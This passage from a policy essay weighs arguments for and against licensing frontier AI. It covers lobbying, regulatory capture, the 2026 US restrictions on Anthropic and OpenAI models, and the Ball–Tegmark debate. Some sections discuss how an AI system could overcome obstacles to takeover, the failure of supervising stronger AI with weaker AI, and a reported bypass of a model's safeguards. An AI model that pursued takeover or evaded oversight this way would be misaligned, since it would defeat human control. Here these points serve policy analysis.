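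Money did not reliably buy agreement elsewhere either. Leading the Future could claim wins for 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress, against 10 of 17 for Public First, but many of its candidates held safe seats and had said little about AI. Byron Donalds, whom it supported for governor of Florida, won and then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Leading the Future's spending may do more to stop bills than to pass them, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a few sympathetic senators can be enough to block one.

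### Bootleggers and Baptists

Opponents of rules say that commercial interest is at least as strong on the other side. Their favourite model, which the economist Bruce Yandle published in *Regulation* in 1983, uses the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales in some southern US states. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers could quietly give those politicians money.

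In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are large companies that want rules to keep competitors out. Economists call the result regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the firms it governs. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) make the charge in general terms, saying that dominant companies use the government to create laws that shut out new startups. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

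A large AI company can profit from rules that restrict it. Suppose a licence costs the company $50 million a year but keeps out a rival that would have cut its annual profits by $200 million. The licence leaves the company $150 million a year better off, so it should want one even if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is zero. Its public warnings would then not be evidence of danger.

The charge that rules protect large companies from small ones is hard to prove, and its strength depends on which companies a rule covers. If an audit and its paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 percent of its revenue, and a startup with $100 million would pay 10 percent. SB 53's heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue, where the same $10 million would be at most 2 percent. SB 1047 covered only models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train.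 Laws with thresholds like these do little to protect the largest companies from small ones. Khan warns that audits and compulsory tests may still act as a "tollbooth" for startups that grow large enough to be covered.

OpenAI's record does not fit the capture explanation very well. A company that wanted a licence to shut out competitors would have kept asking for one, but OpenAI dropped the idea. It looks more like a company trying to keep its own costs down. Anthropic is harder to judge. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, it proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block a model that failed its tests or withdraw one already on sale. Such a rule might hurt less careful competitors more than Anthropic, which already spends heavily on safety. But it would mainly hurt large companies such as OpenAI and Google, not the startups that capture is supposed to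 shut out.

Yandle's model also applies to opponents of AI rules. Their Baptists include free-speech lawyers and academics who defend open research, and their bootleggers are the companies that would have to pay to comply. The model describes how coalitions form on either side. It doesn't show whether the resulting law is good, since the Baptists could be right about drinking even though the bootleggers profited.

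### Marc Andreessen

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the hardest opponent to classify because he thinks the risk is low, objects on principle and has an investment stake.

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He gave no number, but his argument implies a probability near zero. The argument is weak against the risk of losing control of AI, since a system does not have to be alive to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend.

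Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz defend the freedom to build as a principle, promising in *The Little Tech Agenda* to fight for "the freedom to research, to invent, to create jobs". They also have a financial stake, since their firm has invested in many AI startups as well as in OpenAI and xAI.

All three are reasons to oppose most frontier AI rules, so his opposition to any particular rule can't show which of them matters. A few cases are more informative because the reasons support different positions.

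Nobody expects cryptocurrency to cause human extinction, yet Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest donors to Fairshake, which fought strict rules for that industry with the same tactics used against AI rules. Marc Andreessen's principles or his financial stake would therefore be enough to explain why he opposes regulation of a technology he invests in, without a near-zero estimate of AI risk.

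His firm also fought SB 1047, though the bill's $100 million threshold should have reassured him if he cared only about small startups. The firm explained that startups build their products on open models made by large companies, which might stop releasing them if the bill passed. This is plausible and matches what Meta told Wiener. It also means that "Little Tech" and a very large company had the same interests in this dispute, so it is hard to say whose interests the firm was defending.

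Andreessen and Horowitz wrote in 2024 that they would support politicians who support startups and oppose those who oppose startups, regardless of their other views, with no exception for candidates who want to prevent a disaster. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the two men's total political giving in the 2026 cycle at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Less than half of that went to Leading the Future, an AI-focused super PAC, so AI was only one of the causes they paid for.

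If Andreessen came to believe that the risk was 20 percent, his published argument would fail. In another 2023 essay, he wrote that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI would have prevented. Barnett makes the same argument, and a high enough risk of killing everyone outweighs it. But the promise to back startups would still stand as written, and so would the investments. He needs a low estimate to justify his position, but he might hold the position without one. We could confirm this only if he changed his estimate or supported a rule that costs his firm money.

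Andreessen used the bootleggers and Baptists model in his essay. He pointed out that some people who warn about AI are paid to do so, and concluded that readers should be suspicious of them. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen, who is a venture capitalist. In both cases, the sensible response is to check the argument more carefully.

### Why a stake does not refute an argument

Some people with no obvious commercial stake defend several of the companies' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not sell models, also oppose restrictions on open models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan share the companies' doubts about computing thresholds.

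Academics can have commercial interests too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published an article against SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that it would harm open-source development and university research. She had also founded a startup, World Labs, with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Supporters of the bill had commercial interests as well. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation helped to sponsor it, had co-founded a company that tests the safety of AI systems. He gave up his shares after critics pointed out that the bill might bring the company customers. These financial ties don't show whether Li or Hendrycks was right about the bill.

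A company's commercial interest matters most when outsiders can't check its claims. If a company says a test would delay a release by six months, only its own engineers may know whether that is true, and the company has a reason to exaggerate. If it says a threshold based on computing power would miss small but capable models, anyone can check by looking at the models. The first kind of claim deserves heavy skepticism, while the second can be judged on its merits.

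A company's commercial interest can also switch between opposing and supporting rules, so its current position is a limited guide to its future one. Suppose a developer expects to pay $2 billion over ten years in lawsuits about harm from its models. A federal law that cost $100 million to comply with and protected compliant companies from those lawsuits would save it $1.9 billion, so it would probably lobby for that law. Without that protection, it might lobby against the law, even though its view of the danger would be the same.

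Rivals' costs can have a similar effect. Once the audits in Illinois' law begin, a company that already pays for an audit loses little if Congress requires them nationwide, and it gains if competitors have to pay too. If such a company supported federal audits, that would be weak evidence that it had become more worried, just as its earlier opposition would have been weak evidence that it thought the risk was low.

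## Does doubt about regulators' competence weaken as the risk grows?

Doubt about regulators' competence becomes a weaker objection to rules as the risk grows, because a rule that removes a small share of a large danger can still do more good than harm. But someone who thinks officials would remove none of the danger has no reason to support a rule, however high they think the risk is. People with milder doubts might also come to support rules without becoming more worried about AI, if they saw a competent regulator.

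### Why officials might do it badly

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepts that AI companies put the world at risk but still opposes giving governments more control. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects politicians to neglect it, as he thinks they neglect public debt and climate change, and to pay more attention to organised groups that want something now. When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

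Tabarrok's main historical example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes American agencies study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. According to Tabarrok, oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack, so a law that environmentalists fought for now slows the switch to clean energy. He expects licences for AI models, which resemble building permits, to work against their supporters' aims in the same way.

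This is one failure, and the commenter tlevin pointed out that it proves little without a comparison. The Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol worked, so Tabarrok would need to show that AI rules are more likely to resemble the failure than these successes. His prediction that politicians would ignore distant dangers was only partly right. Three American states have since passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, but the federal government acted in 2026 mainly because of cyberattacks, which are an immediate, national threat.

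Another commenter asked why anybody would trust companies instead, since they care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that a company's value depends on its future profits, so its owners look further ahead than politicians do. A retiring farmer doesn't ruin his soil, because he wants to sell the farm. But most of the loss from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so its owners have much less reason to prevent one than the farmer has to look after his soil.

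Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the difficulty of enforcing licences than about regulators' competence. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Normal Tech, 2023), they argued that malicious developers would train models without a licence. To catch them, the government would have to monitor the data centres that rent out computing power, and check ever smaller customers as training got cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, cost less than $1 million to train. In their view, licensing would gain a few years at most.

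A 44-fold fall in seven years means the cost halved about every 15 months. If language models followed the same path, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in a little over four years and $1 million in eight and a half. Whether that is enough time to be useful depends on what defenders could do with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that licensing would concentrate AI in a few large companies and give them even more influence over policy. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could enforce a licence, since a rule that people can ignore does not shut out competitors. Both could be true if honest companies obeyed and criminals didn't. The rule would then greatly reduce competition while doing little to stop criminals.

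Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they asked whether the technology needed to comply exists and whether an agency could enforce the rule. They found problems with all four:

- An agency cannot check what a company discloses unless its staff understand the models.
- The criteria for entering models in a government register may not match the danger.
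- A licence needs a standard of safety that covers every use of a model, which is very hard to write.
- Auditors lack agreed tests, and they have to stay independent of the companies they check.

Guha and colleagues also warn against regulating the wrong thing. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had given students without scientific training useful pointers towards causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that laboratories and raw materials may be easier to control than models. The Wikipedia comparison is out of date because it used the chatbots of 2023, but the point about laboratories still holds, since licensing AI models does nothing to stop an attacker who doesn't use them.

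The usual model for a licensing agency is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, think a simple copy of it would suit frontier AI badly, because the product that officials would be approving is hard to define and the risks are too uncertain for anyone to estimate their probability reliably.

### Rules that usually fail

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Tabarrok in a comment under the essay. He agreed that regulation "often sucks or misfires" but thought a world without it would be in even more danger. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected, saying he distrusts arguments for trying something terrible because the alternative is worse. Kokotajlo answered that he had only said regulation often goes badly, and that Ngo's reasoning would rule out surgery on a patient who will probably die without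 it.

The break-even formula shows when Kokotajlo is right. The licence that cost $50 billion and removed 10 percent of the danger broke even at a risk estimate of 5 percent. Suppose the agency has only a one in five chance of working that well and otherwise achieves nothing. The licence then removes 2 percent of the danger on average and breaks even at a risk estimate of 25 percent. A person who expects regulators to fail four times out of five should oppose this licence if they put the risk at 10 percent and support it if they put it at 30 percent. If the agency had only a one in twenty chance of working, the licence would break even at a risk estimate of 100 percent, so its expected benefit could never exceed its cost.

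All of this assumes that a failed agency only wastes money. Ngo thinks governments might make catastrophe more likely, which is a different objection.

The lower the risk, the less even a perfect rule can reduce it. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause, around the time when AI matches human abilities, would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett, who put the risk at not much above 10 percent, replied that on his view hardly any measure could do that. To agree with Kokotajlo, he would have had to believe that a one-year pause removed nearly all of the danger.

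Kokotajlo wants more of only some kinds of AI regulation, and he answers doubts about officials by choosing rules that need less from them. His minimum is a rule that developers tell the public what their internal systems can do, what goals and limits those systems are supposed to have, and why the developers believe training has produced them. Outside scientists could then criticize a weak explanation even if no official understood it. At the other extreme, he would put all research on the most advanced AI into one United Nations project. He expects companies to try to capture any regulator, and he likes the idea of a pause partly because a simple rule is harder to bend than a complicated one.

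### What happened in June 2026

The American government became much more worried about AI in the spring of 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. The government's behaviour that June therefore gives some evidence about how officials act when they think the risk has risen. In May, on the podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (2026), Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball discussed how Mythos had changed the administration's view of AI risk, and why the executive branch lacked clear legal authority to make companies submit models for vetting before release.

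President Trump withdrew a first draft of an executive order on AI because it might have hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners received it. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The shorter period looks like a result of industry pressure, although companies also had a fair argument, since each week of delay is expensive.

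On 2 June, Trump signed the final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as covered. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

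Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls are national security rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners. The ban included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The two products are the same model, but Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards against misuse and gave a small group access to Mythos with some of those safeguards removed. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the ban the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

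According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order came without a detailed explanation. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic's staff reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said that the American and British governments had helped test the safeguards before the launch.

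If Anthropic was right, the ban barely improved security, because an attacker could have used another company's model. But Anthropic had a lot to lose from the ban, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had not expected them to approve customers one by one. OpenAI said it was responding to a government request, so the arrangement was formally voluntary, but its executives had just seen what happened to Anthropic. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) found no clear criteria for which customers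 qualified.

Both restrictions ended quickly. In late June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the ban. In return, it agreed to look for security problems in its models, work with officials on standards for future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter described in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. OpenAI then scheduled the public release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026).

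The deadline for the classified tests and the voluntary scheme was 1 August. Officials had therefore restricted two companies' best models, and lifted the restrictions, before their deadline for having a method to decide which models were dangerous. The order did not define a covered frontier model. It also provided no new money and did not make clear which agencies would do the technical work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

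### Licensing without rules

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, criticised these events on 26 June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He thought the administration had created a licensing system without admitting it, and that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew how to get a licence. He expected the officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard. He doubted that they could write a good one, because he knew nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. He also thought a standard written that month might be out of date by September.

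The federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was the obvious place to look for experts. According to Ball, it had recently hired a director with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior officials fired him within days. For much of the crisis, the rest of the staff were reportedly under orders to stop work and could not talk to other agencies.

Ball had a personal stake, because he was about to join OpenAI, whose product the government had just restricted. He was also wrong about the refusals, since officials let Anthropic back on the market four days later and OpenAI was ready for a full release within two weeks. His complaint about the missing standard has held up better, because the companies got their approvals by negotiating in private. The Cato Institute also objected to the lack of published criteria and appeals, but it saw this as an abuse of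 power, whereas Ball's main concern was that officials were not equipped to make these decisions.

His account of the costs is useful for the break-even formula. Developers earn back much of what they spend on a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model earned its revenue evenly over six months, the 19 days that Fable was unavailable would have cost Anthropic about a tenth of that revenue. Ball also argues that developers learn how to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use them, so a long delay might reduce safety somewhat as well as revenue.

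Ball calls the security concerns serious and blames the government's lack of preparation in June on officials and their allies who had spent the previous year dismissing those concerns. This suggests a problem with opposing rules on the grounds that officials are incompetent. Once the danger becomes obvious, officials will act whether or not they are competent, so the realistic alternative to a law may be improvised restrictions. He compares AI companies with cryptocurrency firms, many of which decided after a few years of unpredictable enforcement that they would prefer clear rules.

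### What would answer the doubt

The simplest answer is for the government to hire better staff, as it has done before. In 2024 the Commerce Department gave Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, a senior post at its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British equivalent, wrote in a comment under Tabarrok's essay that many capable people there took the danger seriously, though he called the situation "contingent and precious". CAISI's trouble in 2026 supports his caution. A larger budget would not have helped while officials were stopping the staff from working, so Congress would also have to protect the centre from the White House.

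The value of good staff grows with the risk estimate. The weak agency in the earlier table ran a $50 billion licence, removed 1 percent of the danger and broke even at a risk estimate of 50 percent. If another $1 billion a year for ten years raised its effectiveness to 10 percent, the total cost would be $60 billion and the break-even estimate would fall to 6 percent. An opponent who puts the risk at 10 percent is right to reject the weak agency but should accept the strong one. If the extra money had only an even chance of working, the break-even estimate would be about 11 percent, and the same opponent could still reasonably refuse.

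Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest that governments avoid heavy rules for now and build up the ability to regulate well in case they need it. This plan suits someone with a low risk estimate who might change their mind, because governments can pass a law in an emergency faster than they can hire experts. It is less useful to someone who thinks the danger is already high.

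#### Borrowing competence from auditors

Ball would rather rely on private auditors. He doubts that an agency could pay specialists as much as they earn elsewhere or give them enough computing power, and he thinks foreign governments would trust a private body more than a U.S. agency. Under his plan, Congress would turn the state disclosure laws into federal law, and a federal agency or council would license auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. A developer that passed might get some protection from lawsuits or be allowed to sell to the government. The auditors would examine the whole company instead of approving one model at a time, partly because developers may soon update their models daily.

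The obvious weakness is that developers would write the rules they are tested against. Ball accepts this, but replies that nobody else currently knows how to write better rules, and that auditors working inside the companies would learn how. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a paper from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), also concludes that outside audits and incident reports, with government oversight, would let officials check companies' claims without a drastic increase in their own capacity.

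Audits could be worthwhile at quite low risk estimates. Suppose developers' safety plans would remove 5 percent of the danger if always followed, and audits raise compliance from 50 to 90 percent. The audits would then remove 2 percent of the danger. If ten companies each paid $20 million a year for ten years, the audits would cost $2 billion and the break-even probability would be 1 percent.

These figures depend on auditors being honest, which is why Lorica and Guha et al. both stress that auditors should be independent. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers in autumn 2026 would have let developers pay their own evaluators, and AI safety campaigners strongly criticized it. A public body could reduce the problem by choosing the auditors and paying them from a levy on the companies.

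#### A regulator run by the industry

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator would be a mistake.

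Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, think supporters misunderstand why FINRA works. It enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. But the campaign group Better Markets finds little evidence that it polices brokers adequately, and an AI version of FINRA without an agency supervising it would probably do worse. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency with broad powers over technology companies, but this would need the competence that opponents say the government lacks.

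An industry-run regulator could pay high salaries and hire quickly, which would address Ball's worry about staff. It would not address Tabarrok's concern that organised groups bend regulation to their own ends, because the industry is such a group. Narayanan and Kapoor would have more reason to accept licensing if training costs stopped falling, but better staff would not satisfy them if dangerous models keep getting cheaper to build.

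## Why do some people who take the risk seriously oppose licensing?

Some people who take AI risk seriously, such as Dean Ball and Matthew Barnett, oppose licensing because they think it would do more harm than good. Others oppose it because they think it would do far too little. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for about twenty years that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Their estimates of the risk run from far below 1 percent to near certainty, so taking it seriously means something different for each of them.

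### What Ball expects

In September 2025, Ball told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that superintelligence was 80 to 90 percent likely within 20 years. But he thought the odds that such a system would turn on humanity by itself were "quite low", though above zero.

Ball gave a number for the risk later that year in a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on dangerous AI. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the host, Liron Shapira, asked how likely a catastrophe on the scale of extinction would be over ten years without further regulation, and Ball said about 0.01 percent. He later wrote that he had made the figure up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious.

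Ball, who opposes licensing, considers the risk of losing control of AI low. He worries much more about misuse, which he calls an obvious threat, and about concentrated power. He thinks AI could easily produce a society where a few people control the machines, a protected class lives off legal privileges, and everyone else has little say or useful work. He believes licensing would make that outcome more likely.

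In a 2026 essay, Ball gave four reasons why an AI system that wanted to take over the world would probably fail. It would need capital, face systems too complex to predict, lack knowledge that people keep hidden, and run into human oversight. The blogger alont, in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, replies that people overcome such obstacles with far less intelligence, as Soviet spies did when they got into the Manhattan Project. *What if superintelligence is just weak* adds that an AI system would only have to be better than people, not all-powerful.

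Ball's estimate relies on the four obstacles in combination. If a system had a one in ten chance of getting past each, and the chances were independent, it would get past all four 0.01 percent of the time, which matches Ball's figure. But a system that could raise money by fraud would probably also be good at stealing secrets and deceiving its overseers. If getting past the first obstacle raised its chance at each of the others to one in two, it would get past all four 1.25 percent of the time, more than a hundred times Ball's figure. The critics haven't shown that a takeover is likely, but the obstacles don't justify an estimate as low as Ball's.

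### Rules that are hard to undo

Ball objects to licensing mainly because he thinks governments don't yet know what they would be regulating and early rules are hard to undo. His example is how future models will learn. Developers might help a model remember more by giving it far more text to work from at once, which would hardly change how the law should treat it. Or they might build models that keep updating their own weights as they work, in which case a licence for the version that officials had tested would mean little a few months later.

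He sees the Food and Drug Administration as a warning. The agency tests medicines on large groups, which made sense when scientists thought a disease worked in much the same way in everyone. But many cancers differ from patient to patient and need personalized treatments, which are hard to evaluate in such trials. Reform is difficult because an industry now depends on running the trials.

Ball accepts early action where the problem is well defined. For example, a powerful enough quantum computer would break today's encryption, so the US government already sets standards for encryption that would withstand one. For AI, he wants more certainty before he recommends rules that affect everybody, and says that being 60 or 70 percent confident in his own picture of the future isn't enough.

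Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, objected that the situation will never be settled, and that passing a rule early gives officials time to build what they need and learn from mistakes. Demanding more than 60 percent confidence also makes sense only if waiting is fairly safe. An engineer who is 60 percent sure that a bridge will collapse should close it. Ball would answer that an AI rule, unlike closing a bridge, could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

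Evidence of a greater risk of misuse led Ball to support a disclosure rule, but not licensing. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because he doubted that models would soon help people make biological weapons. He had said that a model able to reason through problems step by step would change his mind. OpenAI released o1, which could do this, around the time of Newsom's veto of the bill, and Ball supported SB 53, the disclosure rule, the next year.

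### Could a licence stay narrow?

Ball also expects other interests to take over a licensing agency. AI threatens the work of teachers, actors and therapists, among others, and he thinks their unions and associations would use any official with the power to block a model. An agency Congress created to prevent pandemics could end up blocking a good model because it might replace teachers.

Ball asked Tegmark to imagine a law under which the Supreme Court votes on every new frontier model, considering only whether the model is likely to take over the world. Ball said he wouldn't support such a law but wouldn't worry much about it either. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its model won't overthrow the US government.

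The two men therefore nearly agreed on the narrowest kind of licence, and disagreed mainly about whether politicians would keep it narrow. The state laws on frontier AI have so far stuck to severe risks, but this is weak evidence against Ball's view that politicians would broaden the licence, because none of these laws lets an official block a model. A union or a rival company would have much more to gain from influencing an agency with that power.

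Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Ball worries that licensing would concentrate power. He first took up AI policy to defend open models, because he feared a world in which a single AI company was worth $50 trillion and ordinary people had nothing comparable. He admits he may be wrong about open models, but he argues that nobody knows yet and that a licensing law might settle the question by accident.

Even so, he grants that the conclusion would be different if rogue AI were a real prospect. He said that a global pause "follows naturally" from Yudkowsky's assumptions. Under milder assumptions, he thought governments would have to license access to large amounts of computing power and treat it like uranium. Shapira concluded that the policy disagreement depends entirely on the risk estimates, and that Ball and Tegmark would support similar policies if both put the risk at 25 percent.

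This is only partly right. Ball's fears about unions and concentrated power don't depend on how likely he thinks a takeover is. They would still apply if he put the chance at 25 percent, though he would then have more reason to accept the harms he fears.

Wiblin asked Ball what he would do about a 10 percent risk of rogue AI, and suggested research into how models work, closer monitoring and disclosure. Ball agreed that all of these were worth doing anyway, but thought a danger of that kind would also need an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites.

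### Tegmark's case for an FDA for AI

Tegmark says that the chance of losing control of superintelligence is above 90 percent if governments don't regulate AI in something like the way the FDA regulates medicines. He bases this partly on his own research. He and three students modelled a plan in which people use AI systems they trust to supervise slightly stronger ones, and so on. In their most optimistic scenario, control failed 92 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that every method would fail, because they studied only one method in a simplified model, and Tegmark invited others to publish better ideas.

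His institute had called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that almost any definition would also ban useful systems, such as one that solved most open problems in mathematics.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define it. A company would have to show independent experts that its product was safe enough, with more evidence required for more dangerous products. A translation program would need almost no evidence, while a system that might escape human control would need a great deal, which he thinks no company could currently supply. He compared this to nuclear power, where a company may not start building until it has calculated that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

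Ball answered that aviation officials set standards for a plane's parts, such as the metal in a turbine blade, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Engineers know from experience which standards work, but nobody has comparable standards for a model that can do almost anything. A licensing agency would therefore have to refuse every advanced model or approve some without good grounds. Tegmark would welcome the refusals, since he would rather wait 20 years for superintelligence than get it wrong. Ball thinks they would amount to a ban that Congress had never openly passed.

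Tegmark's favourite example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said that it harmed more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide and very few in the United States, because an FDA reviewer had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The facts support his case better than his own version did, because the FDA kept the drug off the market before anyone there knew that it caused birth defects.

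### Paying for harm or preventing it

Ball prefers to let companies release products unless they are reckless or grossly negligent, and to have courts make them pay for any harm. Over time, people learn which precautions work and turn them into standards. Tegmark agrees that this worked for cars and fire, but he argues that some technologies are too powerful for society to learn from its mistakes, which is why people aren't allowed to buy hydrogen bombs and pay for the damage afterwards.

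Ball concedes much of this. If an AI model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the loss unpaid. The threat of a lawsuit also does less to make companies careful when the possible harm is more than they could pay for.

He would deal with such risks mostly outside the model. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he wants companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and he thinks firms that rent out computing power should know who their customers are, as banks do. He also wants developers to publish how they intend their models to behave and how often the models behave that way.

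Ball uses bank supervision as a model for overseeing the developers themselves. An official who sees a bank doing something legal but unwise can privately tell it to fix the problem and check again in six months. The private auditors he favours could do this for AI companies. He said he was only about 65 to 70 percent happy with the proposal that inspired this idea.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach such duties to the company instead of to each model. A law that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing must specify whether failed training runs and the computing used to generate training data count towards the threshold. Rules for a whole company avoid most of these questions, and can also cover dangers that aren't tied to any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, so their approach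 doesn't rule out licensing the company itself.

Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 shows that someone can accept the risk, and even a law about it, while objecting to one mechanism. Tegmark quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the risk at 15 to 25 percent, but did not say which disaster the figure referred to. The bill would have let the state act against a developer whose precautions it judged inadequate, even if no harm had occurred, and would have created a state office for frontier models.

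Anthropic asked legislators to drop the office and to punish developers mainly when their poor precautions led to a catastrophe. It argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to know which precautions worked. Legislators removed the office and narrowed the state's powers to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic then cautiously supported the bill.

Anthropic's position in the letter had the weakness that Ball admits, which is that a penalty after a catastrophe may come too late or be too small. By June 2026 Anthropic was proposing that the federal government be able to block models. In 2024 it had objected to particular powers in one state bill, which doesn't show that people who share Amodei's estimate of the risk generally oppose licensing.

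### How a rule could add to the danger

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes four ways a rule could create added risk, each as a short invented story:

- **Wasted effort.** A safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities. Her manager makes her spend her time on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the regulator won't approve it otherwise.
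- **Favoured applicants.** A small team wants computing power to study how models work, and the regulator refuses. Large AI companies and defence contractors get permission easily, because officials know them and the forms suit them.
- **Research moves abroad.** A frightened United States shuts down its AI companies. Researchers continue in other countries, and one to four years later the danger is back, in places that care less about safety.
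- **Concentrated power.** A licence for large models wipes out the ones that anybody can download. Everyone has to buy AI from a few companies, which end up running much of the economy and the government.

These invented stories show how a person could think extinction quite possible and still oppose a licence, and the first describes a harm that grows as the danger grows. The essay offers them as patterns, not predictions, and they are not evidence that the events in them would happen.

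A higher risk estimate doesn't answer the objection that licensing would divert effort from safety work. Suppose that AI would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody worked on safety, and that safety work halves this to 10 percent. If a licensing agency then diverts a fifth of the effort into useless paperwork, the work removes only 40 percent of the danger and the risk rises to 12 percent. Licensing would have to remove a sixth of that risk to bring it back to 10 percent. If the starting risk were 80 percent, the paperwork would raise the final risk from 40 to 48 percent, and licensing would again have to remove a sixth of it to break even.

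Evidence that a licence increases the total effort on safety would answer this objection. Tegmark thinks a licence would do so. By his rough figures, the leading AI companies spend about 1 percent of their budgets on safety, while drug companies spend far more on trials because they can't sell a medicine without them. If a licence doubled the work on safety and a fifth of the total went on useless paperwork, there would still be 60 percent more useful work than before. But a regulator that asked for the wrong tests could greatly increase spending without making anyone safer.

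The harm from a few companies dominating the economy need not grow with the danger from AI itself, so a person who came to think extinction much more likely might accept more concentrated power in exchange for licensing.

### What suits 80 percent can look harmful at 10

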